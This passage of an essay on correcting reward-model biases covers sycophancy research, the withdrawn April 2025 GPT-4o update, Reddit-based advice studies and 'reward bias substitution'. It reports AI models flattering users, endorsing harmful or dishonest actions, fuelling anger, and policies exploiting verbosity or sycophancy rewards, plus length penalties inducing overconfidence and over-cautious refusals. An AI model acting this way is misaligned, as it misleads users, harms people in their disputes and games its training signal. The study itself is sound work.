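| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0 → 36.2 | 82.6 → 37.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, school mathematics | 75.6 → 88.7 | 96.3 → 27.6 |

On BigBench, the removal cut bad agreement by about half and good agreement by more. On school mathematics, it increased AllenAI-Llama-8B's bad agreement and reduced its good agreement. Fein and colleagues tested 20 combinations of reward model and question set, and the removal never reduced bad agreement without also reducing good agreement.

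This is largely because the chosen direction contains no information about whether the user was right. A better direction would separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, so Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations to tell the two apart. Its AUC ranged from 0.49, about chance, to 0.77. Similar classifiers reached 0.84 to 1.00 for length and 0.81 to 1.00 for hedging. Fein and colleagues infer that the reward models represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

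The reward models could answer the first set of questions correctly when the user stated no belief, so they did have relevant knowledge. Sharma and colleagues drew on such knowledge by giving the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers, then using the resulting scores for best-of-N sampling. This selected more truthful answers than the ordinary scores did. The method needs no list of false beliefs, but it can only correct mistakes that the reward model can detect.

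In theory, the penalty from Shapira and colleagues avoids Fein and colleagues' problem, because it does not apply when the user is right. But the policy has to learn when to agree, and it will have no label showing whether a new user is mistaken. If it can't distinguish mistaken users from correct ones, it may learn to agree less with everyone.

### Who says the belief is false

To apply the penalty, someone other than the raters whose choices are being corrected has to mark the user's belief as false. If 62% of those raters prefer to hear that muscle turns into fat, their votes support the mistake. A developer can use an answer key for trivia and school mathematics, but has to rely on physiology for the claim about muscle. A rater might well accept the correction after learning the facts, but it would be right even if the rater never did.

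Shapira and colleagues seem to recognise that this goes well beyond repairing the reward model. They write that their analysis suggests sycophancy "acts as a feature of the preference distribution". If so, a reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect what raters chose, and the penalty deliberately makes it less accurate. By contrast, the raters' own choices were the standard for removing a planted phrase or an exaggerated liking for jargon.

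Raters may favour an answer that agrees with a user's false belief because they share the belief, or because they know it is false but prefer a supportive answer. Raters who share the belief are trying to pick the true answer and failing, so penalising agreement with it serves their aim. Raters who know the belief is false have made no factual mistake, and penalising the answer they chose means deciding that truth matters more here than support.

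The developer also chooses a target rate of agreement with false beliefs. If truth were the only concern, there would be no reason to stop at the starting model's rate. In the muscle example, the corrected model still tells users something false 30% of the time, a rate that reflects the starting model's earlier training, including its mistakes. In theory, a penalty of about 2.6 would lower this to 5%. Matching the starting model's rate is more cautious because it keeps training from making the problem worse while changing the trained policy as little as possible. A larger penalty could also do more damage if the detector is unreliable.

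### Contested questions

Some beliefs are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Suppose one user says capital punishment is just and another says it is unjust. If nobody has marked either view as false, the penalty is zero for both. With the rewards from the muscle example, training would raise the model's agreement with each user from 30% to 41%.

Shapira and colleagues count echoing a user's ideological position on a contestable claim as a form of sycophancy, and mention the risk of echo chambers. But their formal definition covers only false beliefs, so the penalty does not apply to this form, which may be a large part of the problem. In the comparisons Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, the preference for agreement with contested moral claims was +14.7 in hh-rlhf and +19.6 in Chatbot Arena.

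A developer could extend the penalty by marking one side of a dispute as false, but that would make the model push back against one of the two users on the developer's authority. Separating false claims from contested ones also takes judgement. The labels used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues include "invalid", "contested" and "religious or value-based", and their grader labelled some moral claims "invalid". The grader's verdicts on agreement with the user matched the majority of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers. But those researchers worked from a shared set of rules, and others might draw the line elsewhere. Even the factual test prompts include a doubtful case, in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. If a model has no favourite colour, the user is mistaken, but it's a stretch to treat a friendly "yes" as a failure to correct a false belief.

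Another approach is to require that an answer not depend on which side the user takes. Sharma and colleagues measured something similar when they asked models for feedback on the same argument, with the user claiming to like it in one version and to dislike it in another. The models of 2023 were more positive when the user liked the argument. Since the argument was the same in both versions, nobody had to judge its quality to see that the feedback was biased. A developer could penalise this dependence in answers about capital punishment without taking a side. A one-sided answer would still meet the requirement if both users got the same one.

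## Approval of flattery in the GPT-4o update and in studies of personal advice

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users in its tests had liked the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days for being too flattering. OpenAI said the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of this behaviour had little to do with false beliefs. There is no reference answer, for example, for whether someone is right to be angry with their sister. A developer who thinks people approve of too much agreement in such conversations needs a standard other than factual truth.

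### How the update came about

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update within a week. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and discussed the training.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI already trained on several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

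A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the weight and the primary signal the rest, the candid answer still leads by 0.18. Another change that adds 0.2 to the flattering answer's total would, alone, leave the candid answer ahead by 0.20. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because its accounts give no results that separate the effects of the changes.

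Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

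The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users try certain updates early. Problems with a model's personality or honesty could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good.

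### The grounds for overruling the test users

Some of the evidence against the update came from users, so OpenAI did not simply overrule them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the withdrawal, mentions users' complaints that the model had become obsequious, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so this disapproval came from a much larger group than the small one that had approved of the update. A company that cared only about approval might also have withdrawn it.

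OpenAI also appealed to standards that don't depend on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, such as its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Human or automated graders can score answers against this document if it clearly distinguishes support from flattery. The scores measure compliance with the rule against sycophancy, but not whether the rule is a good one.

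Testers' judgement is harder to measure. OpenAI could still have testers compare old and new versions without knowing which is which, and it could record how often their doubts about past updates proved justified. OpenAI says these testers have internalised the Model Spec, so their judgement isn't fully independent of it.

The remaining standard is users' longer-term interest. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction", and in its second it referred to people's welfare. These can differ, since someone who relies on a chatbot for constant reassurance may be satisfied with it for years even if the reliance is bad for them. To measure satisfaction, a developer could ask people about the same advice several weeks later. To measure welfare, it would have to randomly assign users to different versions and track what happens to them. *Sycophantic AI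 makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) came closer to this with a study of 12 sessions over three weeks, and its title is the result. Return visits are easier to count, but they are a poor guide if flattery brings people back.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users asked for the old model back, often because they missed its warmth. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protest shows that some people still preferred a warmer model after trying another, which makes their preference harder to dismiss as a passing reaction. But these users had not been using the version withdrawn in April, so their protest isn't evidence that people wanted that degree of flattery.

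### A Reddit verdict as the standard

Researchers can compare a model's personal advice with other people's opinions. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The Decoder reports one case in which the writer had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o responded by praising the writer's intention to clean up and calling the lack of bins unfortunate.

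In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or proposed 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher.

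The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. This seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0%, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On that reading, the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time on general advice, compared with 58% if the figure were a ratio. The human rate was 0% because the study included only posts whose writers had been judged at fault. The rates also exclude answers that took no explicit stand, so for the median model they cover only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, though other ways of counting still put the models well above people.

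Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, use a broader measure. They treat social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's *face*, a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman for the image of ourselves that we want others to accept. These are their results on general advice, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| What the answer does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 72% | 22% |
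| Avoids clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

An answer can do any of these things and still be good. One question came from a mother who wanted more confidence in making friends. The human reply told her to try a group for mothers and babies, while a model first assured her that her feelings were normal. Cheng and colleagues accept that the reassurance may have helped her and leave open how a model should ideally behave.

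They also used their measure to correct a small open model, Llama-8B. They trained the model to prefer a validating answer when the human reply to a question had validated the user, and a non-validating answer otherwise. On the Reddit posts, the model's rate of validation went from 58 points above the human rate to 3 below. On general advice it went from 59 points above to 12 below, which is an overcorrection if the crowd is the standard. Similar training on framing did not help. A plain instruction to be less validating removed validation even where it was appropriate.

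Preference data may explain part of the models' behaviour. In three datasets, 38% of preferred answers to advice questions validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones. Indirect answers were also slightly more common among the preferred ones (58% against 54%). But preferred answers accepted the user's framing no more often than rejected ones, so the preference data don't explain why models accept it so much more often than people do.

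### Asking both sides

A model that disagrees with Reddit may have different values rather than be sycophantic. To distinguish the two, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the community had cleared of wrongdoing, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. A model with consistent values should not clear both parties, but on average the models cleared both in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude and Gemini, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-8B.

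This test requires much less trust in the crowd, because the crowd's verdicts are used only to select the cases. But the model is given only one narrator's account at a time, and a retelling can leave out or soften whatever made the other party look bad. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would endorse only one side, but people who had read only the second version might well have sided with its narrator. A model that blamed every narrator would also get a perfect score, so the test has to be used alongside others that measure the quality of the advice.

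Other researchers now use these tests to find where sycophancy appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies them at each released stage of three models' training. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applies the Reddit tests to the same models through their chat pages and through the interface programmers use, since scores from one may not reflect what users of the other receive. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a course project from early 2026, extends the two-sided test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, and reports less sycophancy. Outside tests matter because OpenAI's own claims may not settle the question. The company presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic, but Cheng and colleagues still found high rates overall.

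### How people rated flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit community that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a seven-point scale after flattering replies than after critical ones.

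| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattery also raised trust. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattering replies, compared with 75% after critical ones. Participants rated replies higher when they believed a person had written them, but flattery affected their judgement of the conflict about equally either way.

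A serious limitation of the experiment with real conflicts is that it compared automatic approval with automatic disapproval, so it doesn't tell us how people would have rated an honest assessment. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version of the model had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Neither was to judge the case on its facts. The critical version would therefore have condemned even a participant who had done nothing wrong, who would have had good reason to give it a low rating and no reason to apologise. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

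The imagined conflicts are better evidence, if the community was right about the four posts. The preference for flattery was also fairly modest in all three experiments. People rated the flattering model less than half a point higher, even when the alternative was a model that condemned them whatever they had done. But a reward model can learn a modest preference, and training can amplify it.

### Whether the crowd or the company knows better

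Researchers who use Reddit voters' verdict to correct participants' ratings are correcting one group's judgement with another's. The voters have the advantage of having no stake in the quarrel, while the person asking for advice would like to be cleared. But the voters hear only one side of the story, share the norms of one largely American community, and can agree and still be wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues got similar results with paid crowdworkers as the baseline, so the findings are less likely to depend on peculiarities of Reddit, though the crowdworkers could share the voters' mistakes.

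The two groups also answered different questions, since the voters judged whether someone had behaved badly and the participants rated how good a reply was. Someone can accept that they were wrong about the rubbish and still prefer to be told gently. The voters' verdict is therefore a reason to correct a reply that clears the writer of blame, but it is not much of a guide to how warm the reply should be.

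Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, questioned the method in a letter to the journal *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because the right one depends on the system's role. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Strangers without a stake are a sensible standard for a neutral opinion but a worse one for a friend's, since a friend would know more of the history and have to live with the consequences of the advice.

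OpenAI is not neutral either. It wrote the Model Spec, employs the testers and decides what counts as long-term satisfaction. If flattery makes people more likely to return, the company has a commercial reason to tolerate it. In April 2025 it withdrew the GPT-4o update despite favourable test results, but only after complaints that could have damaged its reputation. Outsiders can't tell from its explanations how far it acted to protect users and how far to protect itself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of models' behaviour before release. An outside auditor would reduce the conflict of interest, but would still need a standard for how much agreement is too much.

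### The autonomy objection

A user could object that none of these people should decide. Adults choose their own friends, and some choose friends who take their side. If a person wants a chatbot that comforts them after an argument, and knows they are getting one, a developer who makes it more critical for the user's own good is being paternalistic.

The best reply is that the people in these experiments apparently didn't know the model was flattering them. Participants often called the flattering model objective, fair or honest, and in the preprint they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical model. Someone who wants an independent opinion, and approves of a reply because they think it is one, has not chosen flattery, so correcting the model gives them more of what they asked for. Labelling the reply as AI-written doesn't solve this, because they still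 don't know that the AI would have taken their side whatever they had done.

This reply fails for a user who knows the model is biased in their favour and wants it that way. That user's claim is still limited in two ways. First, one person's ratings help train a model that millions of others use, so a right to choose one's own style of conversation doesn't include a right to set the default for everyone. OpenAI's first account points to a partial solution, which is to let users choose among several personalities. Second, the other person in the quarrel may be owed an apology and had no say in how the chatbot was set up.

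### Approval that fades and approval that lasts

A user might give a thumbs-up to GPT-4o's answer about the rubbish, then learn a week later why the park has no bins and that the model tends to side with whoever is asking. If the user now wishes it had corrected them, a developer can treat the thumbs-up as a mistake by the user's own standard, without claiming to know better than the user what good advice is. But the user may instead say that they had guessed as much and had wanted a kind word after a bad day. In that case they still approve of the answer after reflection, and the developer can't justify correcting the thumbs-up by appealing to the user's later view.

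The advice experiments can't show how common each response is, because participants rated the replies straight after reading them. In the experiment with real conflicts, participants learned at the end that the model's stance had been assigned and didn't reflect a judgement of their behaviour. If the researchers had asked for the ratings again at that point, they would have directly measured how much approval fades once people know the stance was assigned.

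Even users' later views should be interpreted with care, because using a chatbot can change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. A user who endorses a flattering chatbot after a year may have thought it over, or may have lost the habit of talking to anyone who disagrees. It would help to ask people who had been randomly assigned to use both a flattering and a candid version, and who knew which was which. Whether approval under such ideal conditions is what makes an answer good is a separate question for the theory of value.

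If users' approval of flattery lasts, a developer can still refuse to reward it, but has to give a reason that the user may reject. The developer could appeal to the interests of the person who is owed an apology, or to a rule that the model shouldn't call conduct justified without good grounds. The model can still be kind in either case, for example by telling someone that they sound exhausted but should have taken their rubbish home.

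## When correcting one bias strengthens another

Most of the corrections so far target one feature of an answer, and their designers mainly checked that feature and the model's general performance. But features tend to occur together in a model's answers, and a reward model may favour several at once. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing the reward for one feature can shift training towards another, and that the usual tests of reward models cannot reveal this.

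### How the pressure moves

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to an answer's score for the extra length of a caveat and subtracts 0.3 because the caveat makes the answer sound less sure, for a net gain of 0.2. If the starting model includes the caveat half the time, ideal training with β at 5 raises that to 73%. A developer then corrects the reward model for length, which removes the 0.5. The caveat now lowers the score by 0.3, and the same training leaves it in only 18% of answers. The answers are shorter, as the developer wanted, but they also sound more certain, although the model's knowledge has not changed.

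The reward model had always rewarded sounding sure, but its reward for length had outweighed this. On a fixed set of test answers, the corrected reward model no longer favours length, and it penalises hedges exactly as much as before. Only the answers that the policy then writes are different. Lamparth and colleagues prove a version of this for corrections that estimate the linear effect of one feature on the scores in a set of answers and then subtract it. On that set, the corrected feature's effect falls to zero and the other listed features' effects stay the same.

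### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test this in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with one of the Skywork reward models. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and trained four times at each penalty with different random seeds. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA, where the model states how likely its answer is to be right, and on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

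| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy, open questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

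Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady under the penalty, which suggests that the model did not simply become less capable. How far accuracy fell on open questions is uncertain, as its 95% interval at the highest penalty was 0.29 to 0.52.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as pressure moving from length to confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but only 4 of those 19 points came from higher confidence, and the other 15 came from lower accuracy. They argue that a length penalty removes hedges, which reward models already penalize. However, they did not test whether the scores of the trained policy's answers depended more on confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions. A model trained to be brief might also lose accuracy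 for reasons unrelated to tone.

The larger penalty also did more than cancel a preference for length. Training without a penalty lengthened the average answer by 12 tokens. The smaller penalty reversed this increase, and at that strength the signs of overconfidence were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The damage was clear only with the larger penalty, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than before any training. Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalties by hand, without estimating how strongly this reward model favoured length, so the larger one may have created a preference for short answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a heavy penalty than about a correction that only removes a bias.

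A length penalty can have side effects other than overconfidence. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, applied the same kind of penalty to three other models and found that the trained policy began giving over-cautious refusals. The paper supports this finding with examples but does not measure the difference from an unpenalised policy.

### Length and flattery

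A length penalty could also encourage flattery if a model's flattering answers tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a link in the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues had used, including only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. They compared 14,375 answers from eight models, adjusting for differences between models and between posts. Answers that endorsed the writer's conduct were on average 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), about the length of a sentence.

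When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the same posts, the verdict was not reliably linked to the length of the written answer. The two measures of flattery agreed on only 72.1% of answers. The lack of a link with length is less important because the verdict came from another query and so does not describe the text whose length was measured.

One explanation for the link is that it takes more words to tell people tactfully that they were wrong. If so, a penalty on every token penalises criticism more than endorsement. But the data show only a correlation. In the training experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave up a right answer when a user pushed back, though the untrained model already did so 65% of the time and had less room to get worse. Penalising length might even reduce sycophancy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Adversarial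 Reward Auditing* (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit a preference for either verbosity or sycophancy also did more of the other. The direction of the effect probably depends on whether the extra words are padding or an explanation of someone's mistake.

### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results of a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original reward model to one trained with the corrected version. They ask whether the *true reward*, meaning the real worth of the answers, rose and whether the average level of any other *spurious* feature changed. A feature is spurious if it does not affect the true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed.

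| Change in true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| None | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

There are five outcomes, counting neutral and harmful substitution as one. Lamparth and colleagues classify the length penalty of 8 as harmful substitution.

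Overcorrection has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one will help. Or the feature being corrected may reflect something useful, as length does when the extra words warn someone on blood thinners about ibuprofen. To tell these causes apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest training with a range of weaker corrections. If none of them beats the uncorrected reward, the correction probably targets the wrong feature.

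Under this classification, any change in another spurious feature counts, even an improvement. If a length correction also made a boastful model less boastful, the result would be a success "with side effects", or a substitution if accuracy stayed the same. A developer using the classification should therefore also record the direction of each change.

### Why a fixed test cannot tell them apart

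The main theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

The proof is a small constructed example. Say the three features are length, confidence and accuracy, and only accuracy has real worth. The reward model adds up all three with equal weight, and the correction removes length. In the test set, the three features are unrelated to one another. Now apply the same correction to four different starting models, whose answers differ only in how length goes with the other two features. With β at 1, and with each feature measured in standard deviations of the starting model's answers, the correction has these effects:

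| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, the starting model's long answers tend to be its less accurate ones, so rewarding length had been holding accuracy down and the correction lets it rise. In the last row, the long answers are the accurate ones, and the correction loses the benefit. The test set, the reward model, the correction and the true reward are identical in every row, so every score on the test set is identical too. (Confidence falls in the middle rows, which is hardly a new bias. With a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence it would rise by the same amount, and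 the proof would work equally well.)

The proof depends on the test answers being unlike those of the starting model. A developer who tests on the starting model's own answers and knows β can use the formula for ideal training to reweight each answer, then estimate what training will do from the weighted averages. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

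Tests that only check which answer scores higher also miss changes in scale. Halving every score preserves the rankings but affects training in the same way as halving β. Corrections often change the spread of the scores, so a policy may behave differently after a correction just because the optimisation became weaker or stronger.

Fixed tests are still useful. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. Their accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of results under best-of-N sampling, and 0.61 with the quality after full training. RewardBench accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to choose which reward models to try, but it can easily miss a side effect of one correction.

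The companion theorem shows that a developer can determine the outcome from the true reward and the average level of every spurious feature in both policies' answers. This is nearly true by definition, since these quantities define the outcome. The theorem is useful because it shows developers which answers to examine, namely those the policies write after training.

### What published corrections report

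Lamparth and colleagues checked 30 published works on correcting preferences and found none that reported this evidence. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 examined their policies' answers and reported an improvement, but did not track other features that might have changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the true reward of their policies' answers. None of the 30 measured its policies' confidence. Some of these corrections may well have succeeded, since the survey assessed only what their designers could show.

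For two of the five, the evidence of a fall comes from re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues, in which each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. One re-test examined Huang and colleagues' length correction. The correction nearly removed the overall correlation between score and length, but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers that selection compares. The table gives the results for each reward model. The win rate is from length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons with the answers that the uncorrected reward model chose.

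| Reward model | Correlation with length, same prompt (AlpacaEval) | Win rate (%) | Accuracy, school mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4 | 32.8 → 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7 | 71.5 → 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1 | 68.3 → 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2 | 71.9 → 71.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2 | 65.8 → 66.2 |

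The correction made the chosen answers slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others. Which models improve is hard to predict, even from the correlation within prompts. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest preference for short answers and had the best win rate. The differences are small, apart from a 3.6-point loss in mathematics for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Lamparth and colleagues also used a single untuned setting, though Huang and colleagues had offered an adjustable one.

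The method by Fein and colleagues did better in the other re-test, with a win rate below 50% only for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent comparison. Neither re-test measured confidence or sycophancy, so where the answers got worse, it is unclear whether the cause was substitution or overcorrection.

### Who decides what is spurious

Every label in this scheme depends on the true reward, which the theory takes as given. It cannot be determined from preference data, because many different rewards fit the same choices. Lamparth and colleagues used accuracy on the open factual questions as the true reward and treated stated confidence as spurious. If they had used multiple-choice accuracy instead, the same twelve training runs would have shown a neutral substitution rather than a harmful one.

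Even if the true reward is factual accuracy, confidence may not be spurious. An AUC of 0.72 means that the model tended to be more confident when it was right. This does not settle the question, because the AUC compares answers across questions and the definition concerns answers to the same question. But if confidence does carry information about accuracy among answers to the same question, it is not spurious under the definition, and the fall in accuracy is an overcorrection.

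Changing the definition of the true reward can even turn a failed correction into a successful one. In the constructed example, suppose the correction raises the starting model's confidence by 0.5 and lowers its accuracy by 0.25, and two designers judge the same answers from the resulting policy. One thinks only accuracy matters, so confidence is spurious, the true reward has fallen by 0.25, and the correction is a harmful substitution. The other thinks that a good answer is one raters approve of, and that raters value an assured tone as much as accuracy. Confidence is then part of the true reward, which has risen by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Length is now the only spurious feature, so the optimization pressure has no other spurious feature to shift to, and the correction succeeds.

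Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They note that whoever targets a feature for correction declares it spurious, and that their results apply whether or not preference data could confirm this. That is right for the theorem, since a fixed test fails for either designer. But "spurious" then reflects a developer's decision about what matters in an answer. A developer who penalises length has decided that length as such is worth nothing, and one cannot tell from the classification whether that decision was a mistake.

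### What to measure

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction use the original and the corrected reward model each to train a policy briefly, or at least to pick answers by best-of-N sampling. They should then compare the two sets of answers on at least length, confidence, sycophancy and some measure of true reward, and could add formatting and hedging. They should repeat the comparison with at least two unrelated starting models, because the theorem shows how much can depend on the starting model. They should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores.

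A length correction may also have different side effects depending on whether it is fitted to people's choices or to language models' choices, because the two groups may favour long answers to different degrees and for different reasons. Lamparth and colleagues suggest fitting the correction to each set of choices separately and checking whether the outcome changes.

A developer who does all this can claim only that the measured features did not change, and the list of features to measure could be long. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) audited the reward model used in the length experiment. It tested 17 attributes and found 10 that the reward model favoured and a language-model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words, which few developers would think to check for, and invented quotations from officials.

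A correction can also leave a policy's average confidence unchanged while making the policy more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right. The AUC would show this for factual questions, but it can't be computed for advice about a quarrel because there is no answer key.

The measure of true reward needs the same scrutiny as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues advise using a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria. If the judge also gives confident answers higher scores, a shift from long answers to overconfident ones may register as an improvement.

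## What each correction was measured against

A correction can succeed by one standard and fail by another. The table compares the standards used to evaluate the main corrections, starting with those closest to the raters' own choices.

| Target of the correction | Standard | Who supplies it | Is it a kind of approval? | What would count as overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon, vagueness and other features of style | Majority verdict on pairs that differ in one feature | Paid raters (for vagueness, three researchers) | Yes | The model favours the feature less often than raters do |
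| A phrase that experimenters planted | Choices made before the tampering | The original raters | Yes | The model marks down the phrase itself |
| Length, on leaderboards | The choice a judge would make between equally long answers | An equation fitted to the judge's choices | Yes, but hypothetical | Fuller answers lose credit for their content |
| Length, in reward scores | No correlation between score and length | The developer | No | Fuller answers lose credit for their content |
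| Confident tone | Correct answers and honest probabilities | An answer key | No | The model hedges when it knows the answer |
| Agreement with false beliefs | The facts, plus the starting model's rate of agreement | Whoever marks the belief as false | No | The model contradicts users who are right |
| Taking the user's side in a quarrel | A community's verdict | Strangers who have read one side | Yes, from people with no stake | The model blames users who did nothing wrong |
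| Flattery in GPT-4o | The Model Spec and users' longer-term interest | OpenAI | Only if "interest" means later satisfaction | The model withholds warmth that does users good |
| Side effects of a length penalty | An assumed true reward | The researchers who define it | Depends on the definition | The true reward falls while other spurious features stay the same |

"Overcorrection" means something different in each row, so a result in one row is weak evidence about another. For instance, a reward model that is neutral about lists is ideal by Li and colleagues' standard but badly overcorrected by the standard of the majority verdict.

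Standards other than approval also depend on human judgement, since people write answer keys and the Model Spec. However, those people are not reporting which answer they prefer.

### Why raw approval is not enough

If raters' choices are the standard, the raters as a group cannot be mistaken. A designer who says that they all prefer long answers too strongly needs a view of what the raters were trying to choose and how they went wrong.

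AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) why better data would not supply this view. He considers a system that infers what a person wants from their behaviour. The system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks that even this easy version of the problem is wide open.

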